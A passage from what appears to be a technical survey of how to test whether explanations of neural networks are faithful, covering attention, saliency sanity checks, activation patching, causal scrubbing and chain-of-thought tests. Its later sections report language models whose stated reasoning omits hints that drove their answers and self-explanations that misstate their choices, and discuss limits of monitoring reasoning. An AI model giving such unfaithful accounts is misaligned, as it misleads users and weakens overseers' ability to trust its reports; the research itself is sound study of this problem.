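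Someone who defends attention weights as explanations can object that the penalised network is a different model. The ordinary surgeon classifier gave half its attention to gender words, so its attention weights would have alerted an auditor. Training another network so that its attention weights hide its use of gender does not make the first network's attention weights unfaithful. The same objection applies to tests that retrain a language model to forget a step of its reasoning.

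This is a good defence of the ordinary classifier, but not of a general rule that words with little attention have little influence. One counterexample refutes that rule, and an auditor who receives a finished model may not know how the developer trained it. She could test that model by changing "he" to "she" in the biographies, which leaves its internals unchanged and keeps the inputs fairly ordinary.

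More recent work on language models is also cautious about attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. The average attention on that word within the instruction was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal that does not directly show what information the model uses.

### Replacing the model's weights with random numbers

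If an explanation depends on what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this into two tests for heatmaps, in which the tester deliberately changes the model to see whether the explanation method responds.

The weight test replaces the trained weights with random ones cumulatively, layer by layer from the output to the input. After each step, the tester compares the new heatmap with the original. In a second version, the tester randomises only one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged. The label test trains a new network on data with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned nothing that helps it classify new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

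Adebayo and colleagues applied the tests to a large ImageNet classifier and to small networks trained on digits or pictures of clothing. Gradients and GradCAM passed because their heatmaps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, and a method that combines it with GradCAM, gave nearly the same heatmaps however many layers were random, and those heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

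For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the pixel rankings also remained similar if they ignored whether scores were positive or negative. But the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately once they took the signs into account.

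To see why, suppose an image has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the model is a weighted sum of them, so the gradient for each pixel is its weight.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained weights | 3 | −2 | 4 | −1 |
| Gradient × input, trained | 0 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Random weights | 1 | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Gradient × input, random | 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 |

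Both heatmaps leave the first two pixels blank and mark the last two, because multiplying by the image always removes its black areas. They look the same to someone who checks only which pixels are marked, even though the signs of the scores have reversed.

### How the task affects the result

An explanation can stay the same after a model's internals are changed because it was correct both before and after the change. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. An untrained network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it too. Similar heatmaps for the two networks would then be correct and would not show that the explanation method ignores the model. ImageNet photographs often have one central object, which could have a similar effect.

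Researchers designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a part of the image that an untrained network would not be expected to favor. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, and each was 99% accurate. In another task, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso.

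In the examples Yona and Greenfeld show, guided backpropagation passed. Its heatmaps marked the object that determined the label and differed from the heatmaps of networks not trained on the task, so the method does respond to the model, at least on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that its earlier failure may have been due to the choice of images. They also worry that the checks are now too weak to be of much use, since plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass.

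This is only a partial defense of guided backpropagation. A developer who applies it to an ordinary photograph and sees the outline of a bird still can't tell whether the network learned anything about birds. The heatmap may be correct, but a random network would have produced much the same one.

### Noise, and layers that stay the same

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight test gives results that conflict with those of perturbation tests. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients when the researchers randomised the model's weights, but clearly better when they blurred parts of the image. Some of the researchers helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their two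 criticisms of the weight test can be checked independently.

One criticism concerns the usual measure of similarity between heatmaps, SSIM. For heatmaps A and B, it includes the factor

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. For identical heatmaps, the covariance is also 1 and the factor is 2.01/2.01 = 1. For two heatmaps of unrelated random noise, the covariance is 0 and the factor is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A low similarity counts as a good result, so a method that ignores the model and draws random dots would do extremely well. Gradients in many networks resemble noise, which could explain part of their success.

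The other criticism is that randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Suppose the lower layers compute x1 + x2 and discard x3. Then x3 cannot affect the output, whatever the upper layers compute, so a faithful explanation must give it a score of zero before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues observed the same thing in photographs, where plain areas such as grass or a lake remained irrelevant after they randomised the upper layers. Some networks also have connections that copy activity past a layer. In one such network, the output scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes stayed significantly correlated with the original scores after the researchers randomised a layer, and a faithful explanation shouldn't change much if the model has barely changed.

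This explains some similarity after partial randomisation, but not guided backpropagation's behaviour when every layer is random, because no learned lower layers remain. The network's design may explain that behaviour. Adebayo and colleagues show that even a one-layer network with random weights can respond differently at edges than in uniform areas, so several methods highlight edges when applied to it.

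Hedström and colleagues later proposed two revised checks. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other measures how much more complex the explanation becomes when all the weights are random, instead of using similarity scores.

### What passing and failing establish

If an explanation method fails a fair test, it is unsuitable for particular uses. Suppose someone shuffles the diagnoses in a set of CT scans and retrains the model. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot show what the original model learned about how scans relate to diagnoses. The tester can conclude this only if they know that the correct explanation should have changed. Adebayo and colleagues offered their tests as preliminary checks rather than a final verdict on existing methods.

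A pass establishes much less, only that something in the explanation changed along with the model. That change may be noise or unrelated to the reasons for the output. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found little similarity between its heatmaps before and after randomisation, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result does not support that conclusion, because random dots would also have produced low similarity.

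How much an explanation changes when the model's weights are randomized is a poor way to rank explanation methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier. One method's explanations could then change more than another's just because the method is more sensitive to noise.

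### Choosing what to put in a component's place

Ablation and activation patching overwrite some of a model's activations without changing its trained weights. The tester has to choose the new values, commonly in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets the activations to 0, mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset, and resampling replaces them with activations recorded on a randomly chosen input.

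Two small models show how much this choice can matter. In both, the correct answer y is 1 or −1, equally often.

- In the first model, component A always outputs 5. The model computes A + y − 5 and answers 1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative.
- In the second model, components B and C both output y. The model answers with the value of B, but uses C if B is 0. It might have learned this if its developers had randomly switched off components during training.

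| Component replaced | Accuracy after zero ablation | Accuracy after mean ablation | Accuracy after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Zero ablation makes A look essential because the later calculation needs A's constant value of 5, even though A carries no information about the input. Zero and mean ablation of B both trigger the backup, so B looks irrelevant even though the model ordinarily takes its answer from B. Resampling reveals B's role because B then gives a definite but often wrong answer, which doesn't trigger the backup.

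A component's mean can also be a value that it never produces. B is always 1 or −1, but its mean is 0. Training doesn't constrain how a model responds to values that never occur, so the response can be arbitrary. Suppose a model that predicts house prices happens to give higher predictions when one component is set to its mean. Mean ablation will look harmful on houses the model overprices and helpful on houses it underprices, even if the component does nothing useful for either group.

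Resampling uses a real value but can still produce a combination of values that never occurs in the unmodified model. In the second model, B and C always agree, but if the tester resamples only B, they disagree in half the runs. Resampling both from the same input keeps them consistent. Resampling only B tests a claim about B given C's actual value, while resampling both tests a claim about the pair.

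Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by replacing everything outside it and measuring how well the remaining components do the task. Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that the resulting scores can change considerably with the ablation method. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state what they replaced and with what.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing uses the hypothesis under test to choose replacement activity. The tester states which feature of the input each part of the network is supposed to carry, then replaces that part's activity with its activity on another input that has the same value of that feature. For parts that are unimportant under the hypothesis, the tester uses activity from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

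Suppose a program computes "x1 or x2" by reading x1 first. When x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, it outputs 1. If the hypothesis is that the first step carries x1, the tester may replace that step's activity with its activity on any input where x1 is 1, and the output stays at 1. If the hypothesis is instead that the first step carries x2, the tester may use activity from any input where x2 is 0, including one where x1 is also 0. The program would then read x2, which is 0, and output 0, so this second hypothesis fails.

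The usual score compares losses, which measure how wrong the model's predictions are:

percentage of loss recovered = 100 × (scrubbed loss − random loss) / (model's loss − random loss)

The random loss comes from matching the model's outputs with the labels of other inputs. If the model's loss is 0.2, the random loss is 1.2 and the loss after scrubbing is 0.4, the score is 100 × (−0.8)/(−1.0) = 80%. That does not mean the hypothesis explains 80% of the model. Always giving each of two classes a probability of 0.5 uses no information about the input, but it has a loss of about 0.7 under a common measure of loss, so it would score 50% here.

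The score is also an average, so errors can cancel. If scrubbing raised the loss by 0.1 on half the inputs and lowered it by 0.1 on the others, the score would be 100%, even though the model's behaviour had changed on every input.

Causal scrubbing has another weakness that matters more for the mechanism view. It lets the tester rewrite the network as any calculation that gives the same output for every input, and then explain the rewritten version. This is useful when one component does several jobs, because the tester can write each job as a separate term. But the program that reads x2 first gives the same outputs as the one that reads x1 first, so with no limit on rewriting, a hypothesis about the wrong program could pass the test.

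### Patches that work through a dormant path

Researchers often patch only part of a component's activity, such as one direction in a space of many numbers. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such a patch can change the output through a path that is normally dormant. Consider a network with three internal values, a, b and c. The input x is 1 or −1, and

a = x, b = x, c = 0, output = a + 2c

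All the information travels through a. The value b also contains x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The value c could affect the output, but it is always 0. Suppose we run the network on x = −1 and patch in activity from a run on x = 1.

| Patch | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| a | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| b and c | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Only the sum b + c | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

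In the last row, the tester changes the sum b + c from −1 to 1 and leaves the difference b − c at −1, so b becomes 0 and c becomes 1. The output switches to 1, as it would if the input had been 1. This happens only because the partial patch copies information from b, which the output ignores, into c, which is never active on a real input. Replacing b and c completely has no effect. The partial patch could therefore mislead the tester into concluding that the network stores x in the sum of b and c and uses it there.

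Wu and colleagues replied that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also cover explanations most people would find reasonable. They attributed the illusions reported in real networks to the way the experiments had trained and evaluated the patches. The small network is easy to judge because c is always exactly 0. In a real network, a value like c might vary a little on ordinary inputs, and it would be much harder to tell whether the patch had created a new path or strengthened one the model already used.

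### How often patches create unfamiliar states

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured how far three common intervention methods move a network from its ordinary states. The first shifts activity by the average difference between two groups of inputs. The second uses a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the activity from a small number of learned features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which direction to patch.

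For each method, the researchers compared the distance between altered and ordinary states with the distance between two samples of ordinary states. The first distance was larger in every case, even for methods that produce the expected behaviour with high accuracy. A successful patch therefore does not guarantee that the altered state resembles an ordinary one.

An altered state can be far from the model's usual states without making the result misleading. In the network with a, b and c, setting b to 1,000 would create a very unfamiliar state without affecting the output, because nothing later uses b. Setting c to 1 is a much smaller change, but it reverses the output. A tester therefore needs to know whether the later layers respond to the unfamiliar part of the state. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* offers a different remedy, a validity condition that requires training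 to have prepared the model for the altered states.

### When an internal change is good evidence

An intervention gives good evidence about how a model normally works when it moves the model between states that it would enter anyway. Suppose a tester suspects that one component of the surgeon classifier carries the person's gender. She writes two versions of a biography that differ only in their pronouns, records the component's whole activity on the "he" version and inserts it while the model reads the "she" version. If the component carries gender to the output, the model's answer should move towards its answer for the "he" version.

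She also needs a control: if she inserts activity from a biography of another woman who works at a different hospital, the answer should stay roughly the same. If the answer changes as much as in the main test, the component carries something besides gender or the patch itself is disturbing the model. If patching one direction within the component has an effect but patching the whole component has none, she should suspect that the patch has activated a dormant path.

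Finding no effect is weaker evidence, since another component may have compensated, as C did for B. The tester can patch a component and its likely backups at the same time, but real networks have too many combinations to try them all. A large effect that appears only with zero ablation is also inconclusive, because later layers may depend only on a constant part of the component's output.

As with altered inputs, how closely the internal state must resemble those the model normally produces depends on the claim. An engineer who wants to know whether a network will still work without a component should switch that component off.

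## Tests of a language model's own stated reasons

To test a language model's chain of thought, or the explanation it gives when a user asks why, a tester changes the prompt, the reasoning text or the model and checks whether the stated reasons fit what happens. Such explanations contain no importance scores to compare and no component to patch. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that about a quarter of papers centred on chain of thought explicitly treat it as an interpretability technique, and advises researchers not to rely on it without further verification.

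### Hints that change the answer

The best-known test uses a planted hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Choose a different option at random and ask again, adding a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If it doesn't, count it as unfaithful.

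Turpin and colleagues (2023) used hints such as a suggested answer, or worked examples in which the right option was always A. The models they tested are long out of date, but later researchers kept the design. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tried it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. When Claude used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek. Chains of thought were also less faithful on harder questions. They conclude that monitoring a model's reasoning is unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic behaviour reliably, at least when the model can do the task without writing its reasoning down.

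Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. For every dataset and type of hint, at least 80% of the chains of thought didn't mention the hint. Nearly all left it out when it was a line of metadata containing the answer, or black squares marking the right options in the worked examples and the hinted option in the question. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B also had high omission rates, although these fell as low as 65% on one dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) likewise found that how the tester presents a cue affects the result.

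Testers assume that the content of the hint caused the switch. Suppose adding a harmless sentence to the prompt changes a model's answer on 12% of questions. With four options, about a third of those switches, or 4% of all questions, will land on the hinted option by chance. If the hint moves 20% of answers to that option, a fifth of those switches may be unrelated to what the hint said, and it would be right for the reasoning to leave the hint out. A tester can estimate this share by adding a sentence of similar length that contains no hint.

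Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, add that the model may not recognise the cue, in which case we should not expect its explanation to mention it. But a reader would still not learn from the explanation why the answer changed.

### Whether an incomplete account is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that an account can leave out an influence and still be accurate about what it includes. A transformer spreads its computation over many components at once, and a few sentences can't report all of it. They therefore reject testers' further assumption that a faithful account would mention the hint.

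A hint might draw the model towards option C, so that the model writes an argument for C and that argument leads it to answer C. Alternatively, the hint might settle the answer while the argument has no effect. The text might be the same in both cases and omit the hint, so the test gives the same result. The test can also be too generous, because a text that mentions the hint passes even if something else drove the answer. Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers will respond by training models to mention planted hints rather than to report their real reasons.

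An incomplete account of a model's reasons may contain nothing false and still be inadequate. If a credit notice mentions income but leaves out race, the main reason for the refusal, it contains nothing false but omits what an auditor most needs to know. Similarly, a chain of thought that omits a hint is faithful if it is presented only as steps that contributed to the answer, but the omission is a flaw if readers take it as a list of the main reasons.

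Zaman and Srivastava looked for evidence that the omissions were due to compression. They reasoned that if a model merely leaves the hint out of a short account, it should mention the hint in some other attempt. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept the ones that switched to the hinted answer. If c of these n responses mention the hint, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen responses does so is

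faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B scored close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black squares, the scores hardly rose as k increased.

A model can score 0.9 even if it omits the hint in about seven responses out of eight. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 responses would mention it 89% of the time. A user normally reads only one response, so a high score doesn't mean that the user is likely to see the hint mentioned.

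Zaman and Srivastava reply that occasional faithfulness would not produce a steady rise in faithful@k, or such different curves for different hints. Neither point is convincing. The formula guarantees that faithful@k never falls as k grows, and if only one response in 1,000 mentioned the metadata, the score at k = 16 would still be below 2%, so the curve would look flat. They also suggest that tight token limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness, but drawing more responses doesn't make any of them longer.

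### How much of the hint's effect passes through the text

Their other evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides the hint's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through the reasoning text. The tester combines prompts and texts from different runs and measures the probability of the hinted answer. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Prompt | Reasoning text | Probability of the hinted answer |
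|---|---|---|
| Without hint | Written without hint | 0.10 |
| With hint | Written without hint | 0.30 |
| Without hint | Written with hint | 0.50 |

The direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the indirect effect is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, so the text matters more here than the hint's presence in the prompt.

For texts that did not mention the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata, and the indirect effect with the black squares. In Qwen-3-32B, the texts written with the metadata made the hinted answer less likely.

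These results are evidence that the stated reasoning sometimes influences the answer, but they don't show that it gives the real reasons. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be C", inserting it after the original question will make C more likely, even if the model wrote that sentence only because of the hint. The method also combines a prompt with reasoning that the model wrote for a different prompt, so the input may be unusual.

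Zaman and Srivastava also examined the models with the logit lens, a method that translates a layer's intermediate activity into candidate words. Even when the text never mentioned the hint, words such as "professor" sometimes appeared among the top five candidates, often near the word "answer", after "however", or at the start of a numbered step. So information about the hint was available as the model wrote, but as with probing, this doesn't show that the model used it.

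### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed the chain of thought itself, in four ways:

- Early answering: cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer.
- Adding mistakes: insert an error and let the model continue from there.
- Filler tokens: replace the reasoning with dots.
- Paraphrasing: reword the beginning and let the model write the rest.

In the first three tests, an unchanged answer counts as a sign of unfaithfulness, because the reasoning apparently did not matter. In the fourth test, a changed answer counts as a sign of unfaithfulness, because the meaning stayed the same.

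The first three tests assume that the model needs its written reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank note that chain of thought improved performance only marginally in Lanham and colleagues' experiments, so the tests cannot distinguish a model that ignores its reasoning from one that can answer from the question alone. Written reasoning may also be accurate even when the model doesn't need it. For example, a model could multiply two numbers internally and then write down the same multiplication. Deleting the text would not change the answer, even though the text correctly described the calculation.

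The tests also make the model continue from text it would not have written. Suppose its reasoning is "17 × 6 = 102, and 102 + 5 = 107", and the tester changes 102 to 112. If the final answer becomes 117, the model used the altered number. If the answer stays at 107, the tester counts the reasoning as unfaithful, but the model may have recalculated the product because the error was unlike its usual text. It could still have used its original reasoning to reach the original answer. Truncating the reasoning mid-sentence causes a similar problem. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* warns that a change in the model's score may then reflect its sensitivity to unfamiliar text.

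Zaman and Srivastava applied the filler-token test to texts that the hint test had called unfaithful. For the small models, more than 20% of these texts passed as faithful in many settings, and 60% did for Llama-3.2-3B with the black-squares hint. For the larger models, the share reached 72% with the black-squares hint but was close to zero in nearly every case with the metadata hint. The tests disagree because the hint test checks whether the text reports the hint, while the filler-token test checks whether the answer depends on the text.

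### Making the model forget a step

Tutek and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning by changing what the model had learned. They picked one step of the chain of thought and trained the model to make that step less likely, with a penalty for changing its other outputs. They then asked the question again and had the model answer without writing any reasoning. If the answer changed, they counted the step as faithful, and they counted the whole chain as faithful if at least one of its steps was.

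Zaman and Srivastava ran this test on texts that had failed the hint test. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least 50% of the texts they could evaluate passed on every dataset and hint. Llama-3-8B gave similar results with one exception, and Gemma-3-4B scored lower. Gemma did comparatively well on filler tokens, so which model looked more faithful depended on the test.

The result applies to a retrained model. Training a model to forget "penguins can't fly" might also weaken other facts about birds, and that could change the answer. The penalty limits this damage but doesn't rule it out. A chain also passes more easily because unlearning only one of its steps has to change the answer. If unlearning an irrelevant step changed the answer 10% of the time, and the steps were independent, a chain of five irrelevant steps would pass 41% of the time. Unlearning unrelated sentences of similar length would show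 how much of the result is due to damage to other facts.

The test works only on questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought, so the model didn't need the written reasoning to reach its answer. A pass therefore suggests that the text contains a fact the model relies on when it answers directly, but it doesn't show that the model reasoned through the written steps. A failure is also inconclusive, since the model may have a second way to reach the same answer.

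### Checking an explanation in a new session

A tester can check some self-explanations by asking the model again. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, give the example of a model that rejects a job applicant. The tester asks the model for a small edit to the CV that would make it accept the applicant, then submits the edited CV in a new session, where the model cannot see the earlier request. If the model now accepts the applicant, the explanation passes.

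The researchers also asked the model for two kinds of explanation based on removing words. In one, the model listed the most important words and the researchers replaced them with a redaction mark. In the other, the model did the redacting. Either explanation passed if the model could no longer classify the redacted text and answered "unknown".

The results come from 2023 models, so they are now mainly of historical interest. On film reviews, the edits were more faithful for Llama 2, the word lists for Mistral 7B and the redactions for Falcon 40B. For Llama 2 70B, the edits worked only on film reviews, and the word lists only on two of the other three datasets. Madsen and colleagues conclude that users should not trust self-explanations in general.

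Madsen and colleagues regard a failed check as less informative than a pass, because a different prompt might have produced a better explanation. But a pass can also show less than it seems to. Changing "excellent" to "awful" in a review would make almost any competent classifier call it negative. This confirms the claim "with this edit, I would have answered differently", but the model may have based its original answer on another word. They acknowledge that a model that redacted a whole paragraph would also pass, although they didn't see this happen.

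They used only inputs that the model had classified correctly. Otherwise, a model that mistook a positive review for a negative one could pass without editing it, because the prompt would ask it to make the review negative. The precaution was sensible, but it leaves the model's mistakes unexamined.

### Consistent outputs and the process behind them

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. A tester compares some of the model's outputs with others and learns whether they are consistent, but not how the model produced them. Different parts of the network might produce the answer and the explanation, and the two could still match because the model learned from text in which people's answers and explanations match. Parcalabescu and Frank consider consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

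This argument is strong against claims about the model's process but weaker against claims about its behaviour. If the claim is only that a certain edit would change the answer, making the edit tests the whole claim, whatever happened inside the network. The argument also applies less directly to the unlearning test, which changes the network's weights.

The tests also don't all measure the same kind of consistency. Parcalabescu and Frank ran them on the same 11 open models and five tasks and got widely differing results. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, ranked self-explanations by two faithfulness scores, one from Madsen and colleagues. The scores could disagree substantially, so the choice of score affected which explanations ranked as most faithful. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness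 under Optimization* (2026) examines whether improving one such score improves the others, without claiming that any of them is valid.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a measure that avoids editing the input. It uses approximate Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of scores. They describe this as a small step towards the model's internals and still call it a measure of consistency. CC-SHAP relies on one explanation method to check another. It also requires the same words to matter for both outputs, which is open to doubt. For example, a model needs the name Anna to write "the reviewer, Anna, called the film dull", although the name may not have affected its answer.

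### Predicting what the model will do next

Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) quote this statement in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and argue that the older tests work less well as models improve. If a capable model follows a misleading hint on 2 of 1,000 questions, the tester has only two chains of thought to examine.

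*What faithfulness metrics should general claims about CoT* argues that a general claim about faithfulness is acceptable in a research paper that defines the term, but not in a system card (a developer's report on a model), because equally valid measures could lead to the opposite conclusion. One such measure is how much hidden information a model can encode in a given length of text.

Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Their test has four steps:

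1. Give the model a case, such as a patient's details, and record its answer and explanation.
2. Find a real case in the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. Ask another language model to predict the first model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. Compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

They report the improvement as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

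normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases, with five models as predictors. Explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger Qwen models gave more informative explanations, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size. The conclusions were the same when chains of thought replaced the explanations shown to users.

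They also counted "highly misleading" explanations, after which all five predictors were wrong:

| Model | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.8% |

GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The stated principle would have led to inaction both times, so it can't fully explain either model's choices.

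Some wrong predictions are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness. Each model answered each case only once, and its answers to some borderline cases may change from run to run, so even a faithful explanation could sometimes lead to a wrong prediction. Interpreting the errors also requires knowing how often all five predictors would have been wrong without the explanation.

The gains support the claim that self-explanations contain information about how a model will behave on similar cases, but they are weaker evidence about why it gave a particular answer. An explanation that ends "but this was a close call" could help a predictor guess that the next answer will differ, without naming any feature the model used. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues attribute this advantage to self-knowledge,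 but part of that knowledge could be about how close the decision was.

### Language models as judges

Many of these tests use another language model as a judge to read the stated reasoning. In the hint test, the judge has to decide whether a mention of the hint counts as acknowledging its use. A word search is not enough, because the reasoning might mention the hint only when comparing it with an answer already reached.

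Zaman and Srivastava used gpt-oss-20b as the judge and compared its decisions with their own. The judge agreed with them 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. These figures would fit a sample in which 16 of every 100 texts mentioned the hint, and the judge found 5 of them, missed 11 and wrongly flagged 9 others. In that sample, a judge that always answered "not mentioned" would have agreed with the researchers 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the filler-token and unlearning tests using only texts that contained no words from the hint. Their conclusions did not change, but the rates from the hint test itself remain uncertain.

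Asking a language model to judge whether the reasoning is faithful creates a more serious problem. The judge sees the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not how the tested model reached that answer. It can check whether each step follows from the last and whether any are missing, but a model could write a flawless argument for an answer it had already chosen. The judge would tend to reward plausibility, as a human reader might. The predictors in Mayne and colleagues' test are also language models, but researchers can check their predictions against the tested model's next answer.

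### Experts and edited models as answer keys

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses expert annotations as the answer key for whether a particular chain of thought is faithful, so a tester can measure how often a detection method agrees with experts. But these labels are judgements the experts make from the text. The experts can spot a contradiction or an answer that doesn't follow, but they can't see a hidden cause that left no trace in the reasoning.

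*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, also by Zaman and Srivastava, instead gets its labels by editing the model. For example, the researchers teach one copy that Berlin is the capital of France and another that London is. Both copies should deny that Paris is the capital, but "because Berlin is" should be faithful only to the first. Causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs that a score ranks correctly, so guessing would get 0.5.

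The table shows the results for chain-of-thought scores on simple facts and on questions that require several steps of reasoning:

| Score | Facts, Qwen2.5-7B | Facts, Gemma-2-9B | Several steps, Qwen2.5-7B | Several steps, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
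| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

On simple facts, the filler-token score appeared to work well for Qwen, but for Gemma it usually rated the wrong explanation higher. The paraphrasing score was the most reliable across all four tasks, but it beat guessing significantly in only five of eight measurements. No score beat guessing significantly on the multi-step questions. Tests of Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters showed no consistent improvement with size.

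Ties are again part of the problem, since many faithfulness tests give only a yes or no and count a tie as a failure. On simple facts with Qwen, the filler tokens test scored 0.008 in its yes-or-no form and 0.824 when the researchers measured the change in the model's confidence instead.

Even the higher figure may not mean the test is sensitive to faithfulness. The filler test replaces both explanations with the same dots, so if the score is the fall in the answer's probability, the explanation that made the answer more probable gets the higher score. An explanation can do that by arguing well for the answer, whether or not it describes how the model would have reached the answer unaided.

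In the main experiments, the researchers made the edits by putting the new fact in the prompt rather than changing the model's weights, so an explanation counts as faithful if it matches the information in the prompt. When they instead edited the weights on three of the tasks, the scores were lower, but the results correlated strongly with the original ones.

An edit was judged to have worked if the matching explanation was less surprising to the model than the other one. Edits to simple facts nearly always passed this test, but those for a task about analogies between countries and cities passed less than half the time, probably because they contradicted well-known facts. CC-SHAP had its best result on that task, 0.939 for Gemma, but many of the labels may have been wrong because so many edits failed the test.

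The researchers also wrote most of the tested explanations themselves, because the models' own explanations often failed to mention the edited fact. When they used Qwen's own explanations instead, the scores were generally lower, though again strongly correlated with the originals. A successful edit can establish which of two statements fits the planted fact, but establishing that the model used that fact to reach its answer also requires showing that the answer changes when the fact does.

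## Whether a verdict carries over to other data, models and scores

The filler-token score seemed to work on simple facts for Qwen but not for Gemma, so a researcher who had tried only Qwen might have recommended it for chains of thought in general. Similarly, when an explanation method passes a test on one dataset and one model, people who then call it faithful without qualification are assuming that whatever made it work there also holds for other datasets and models.

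### One method on different datasets and models

Madsen and colleagues compared four attribution methods on eight datasets using Recursive ROAR, which masks top-ranked words and retrains the model in rounds. Two datasets contain film reviews, two contain hospital notes, one (SNLI) contains sentence pairs, and three (bAbI) contain artificial puzzles about short texts. They trained a BiLSTM with attention and a RoBERTa model five times each on every dataset. The table shows some of the average RACU scores. A negative score means that a method did worse than masking random words.

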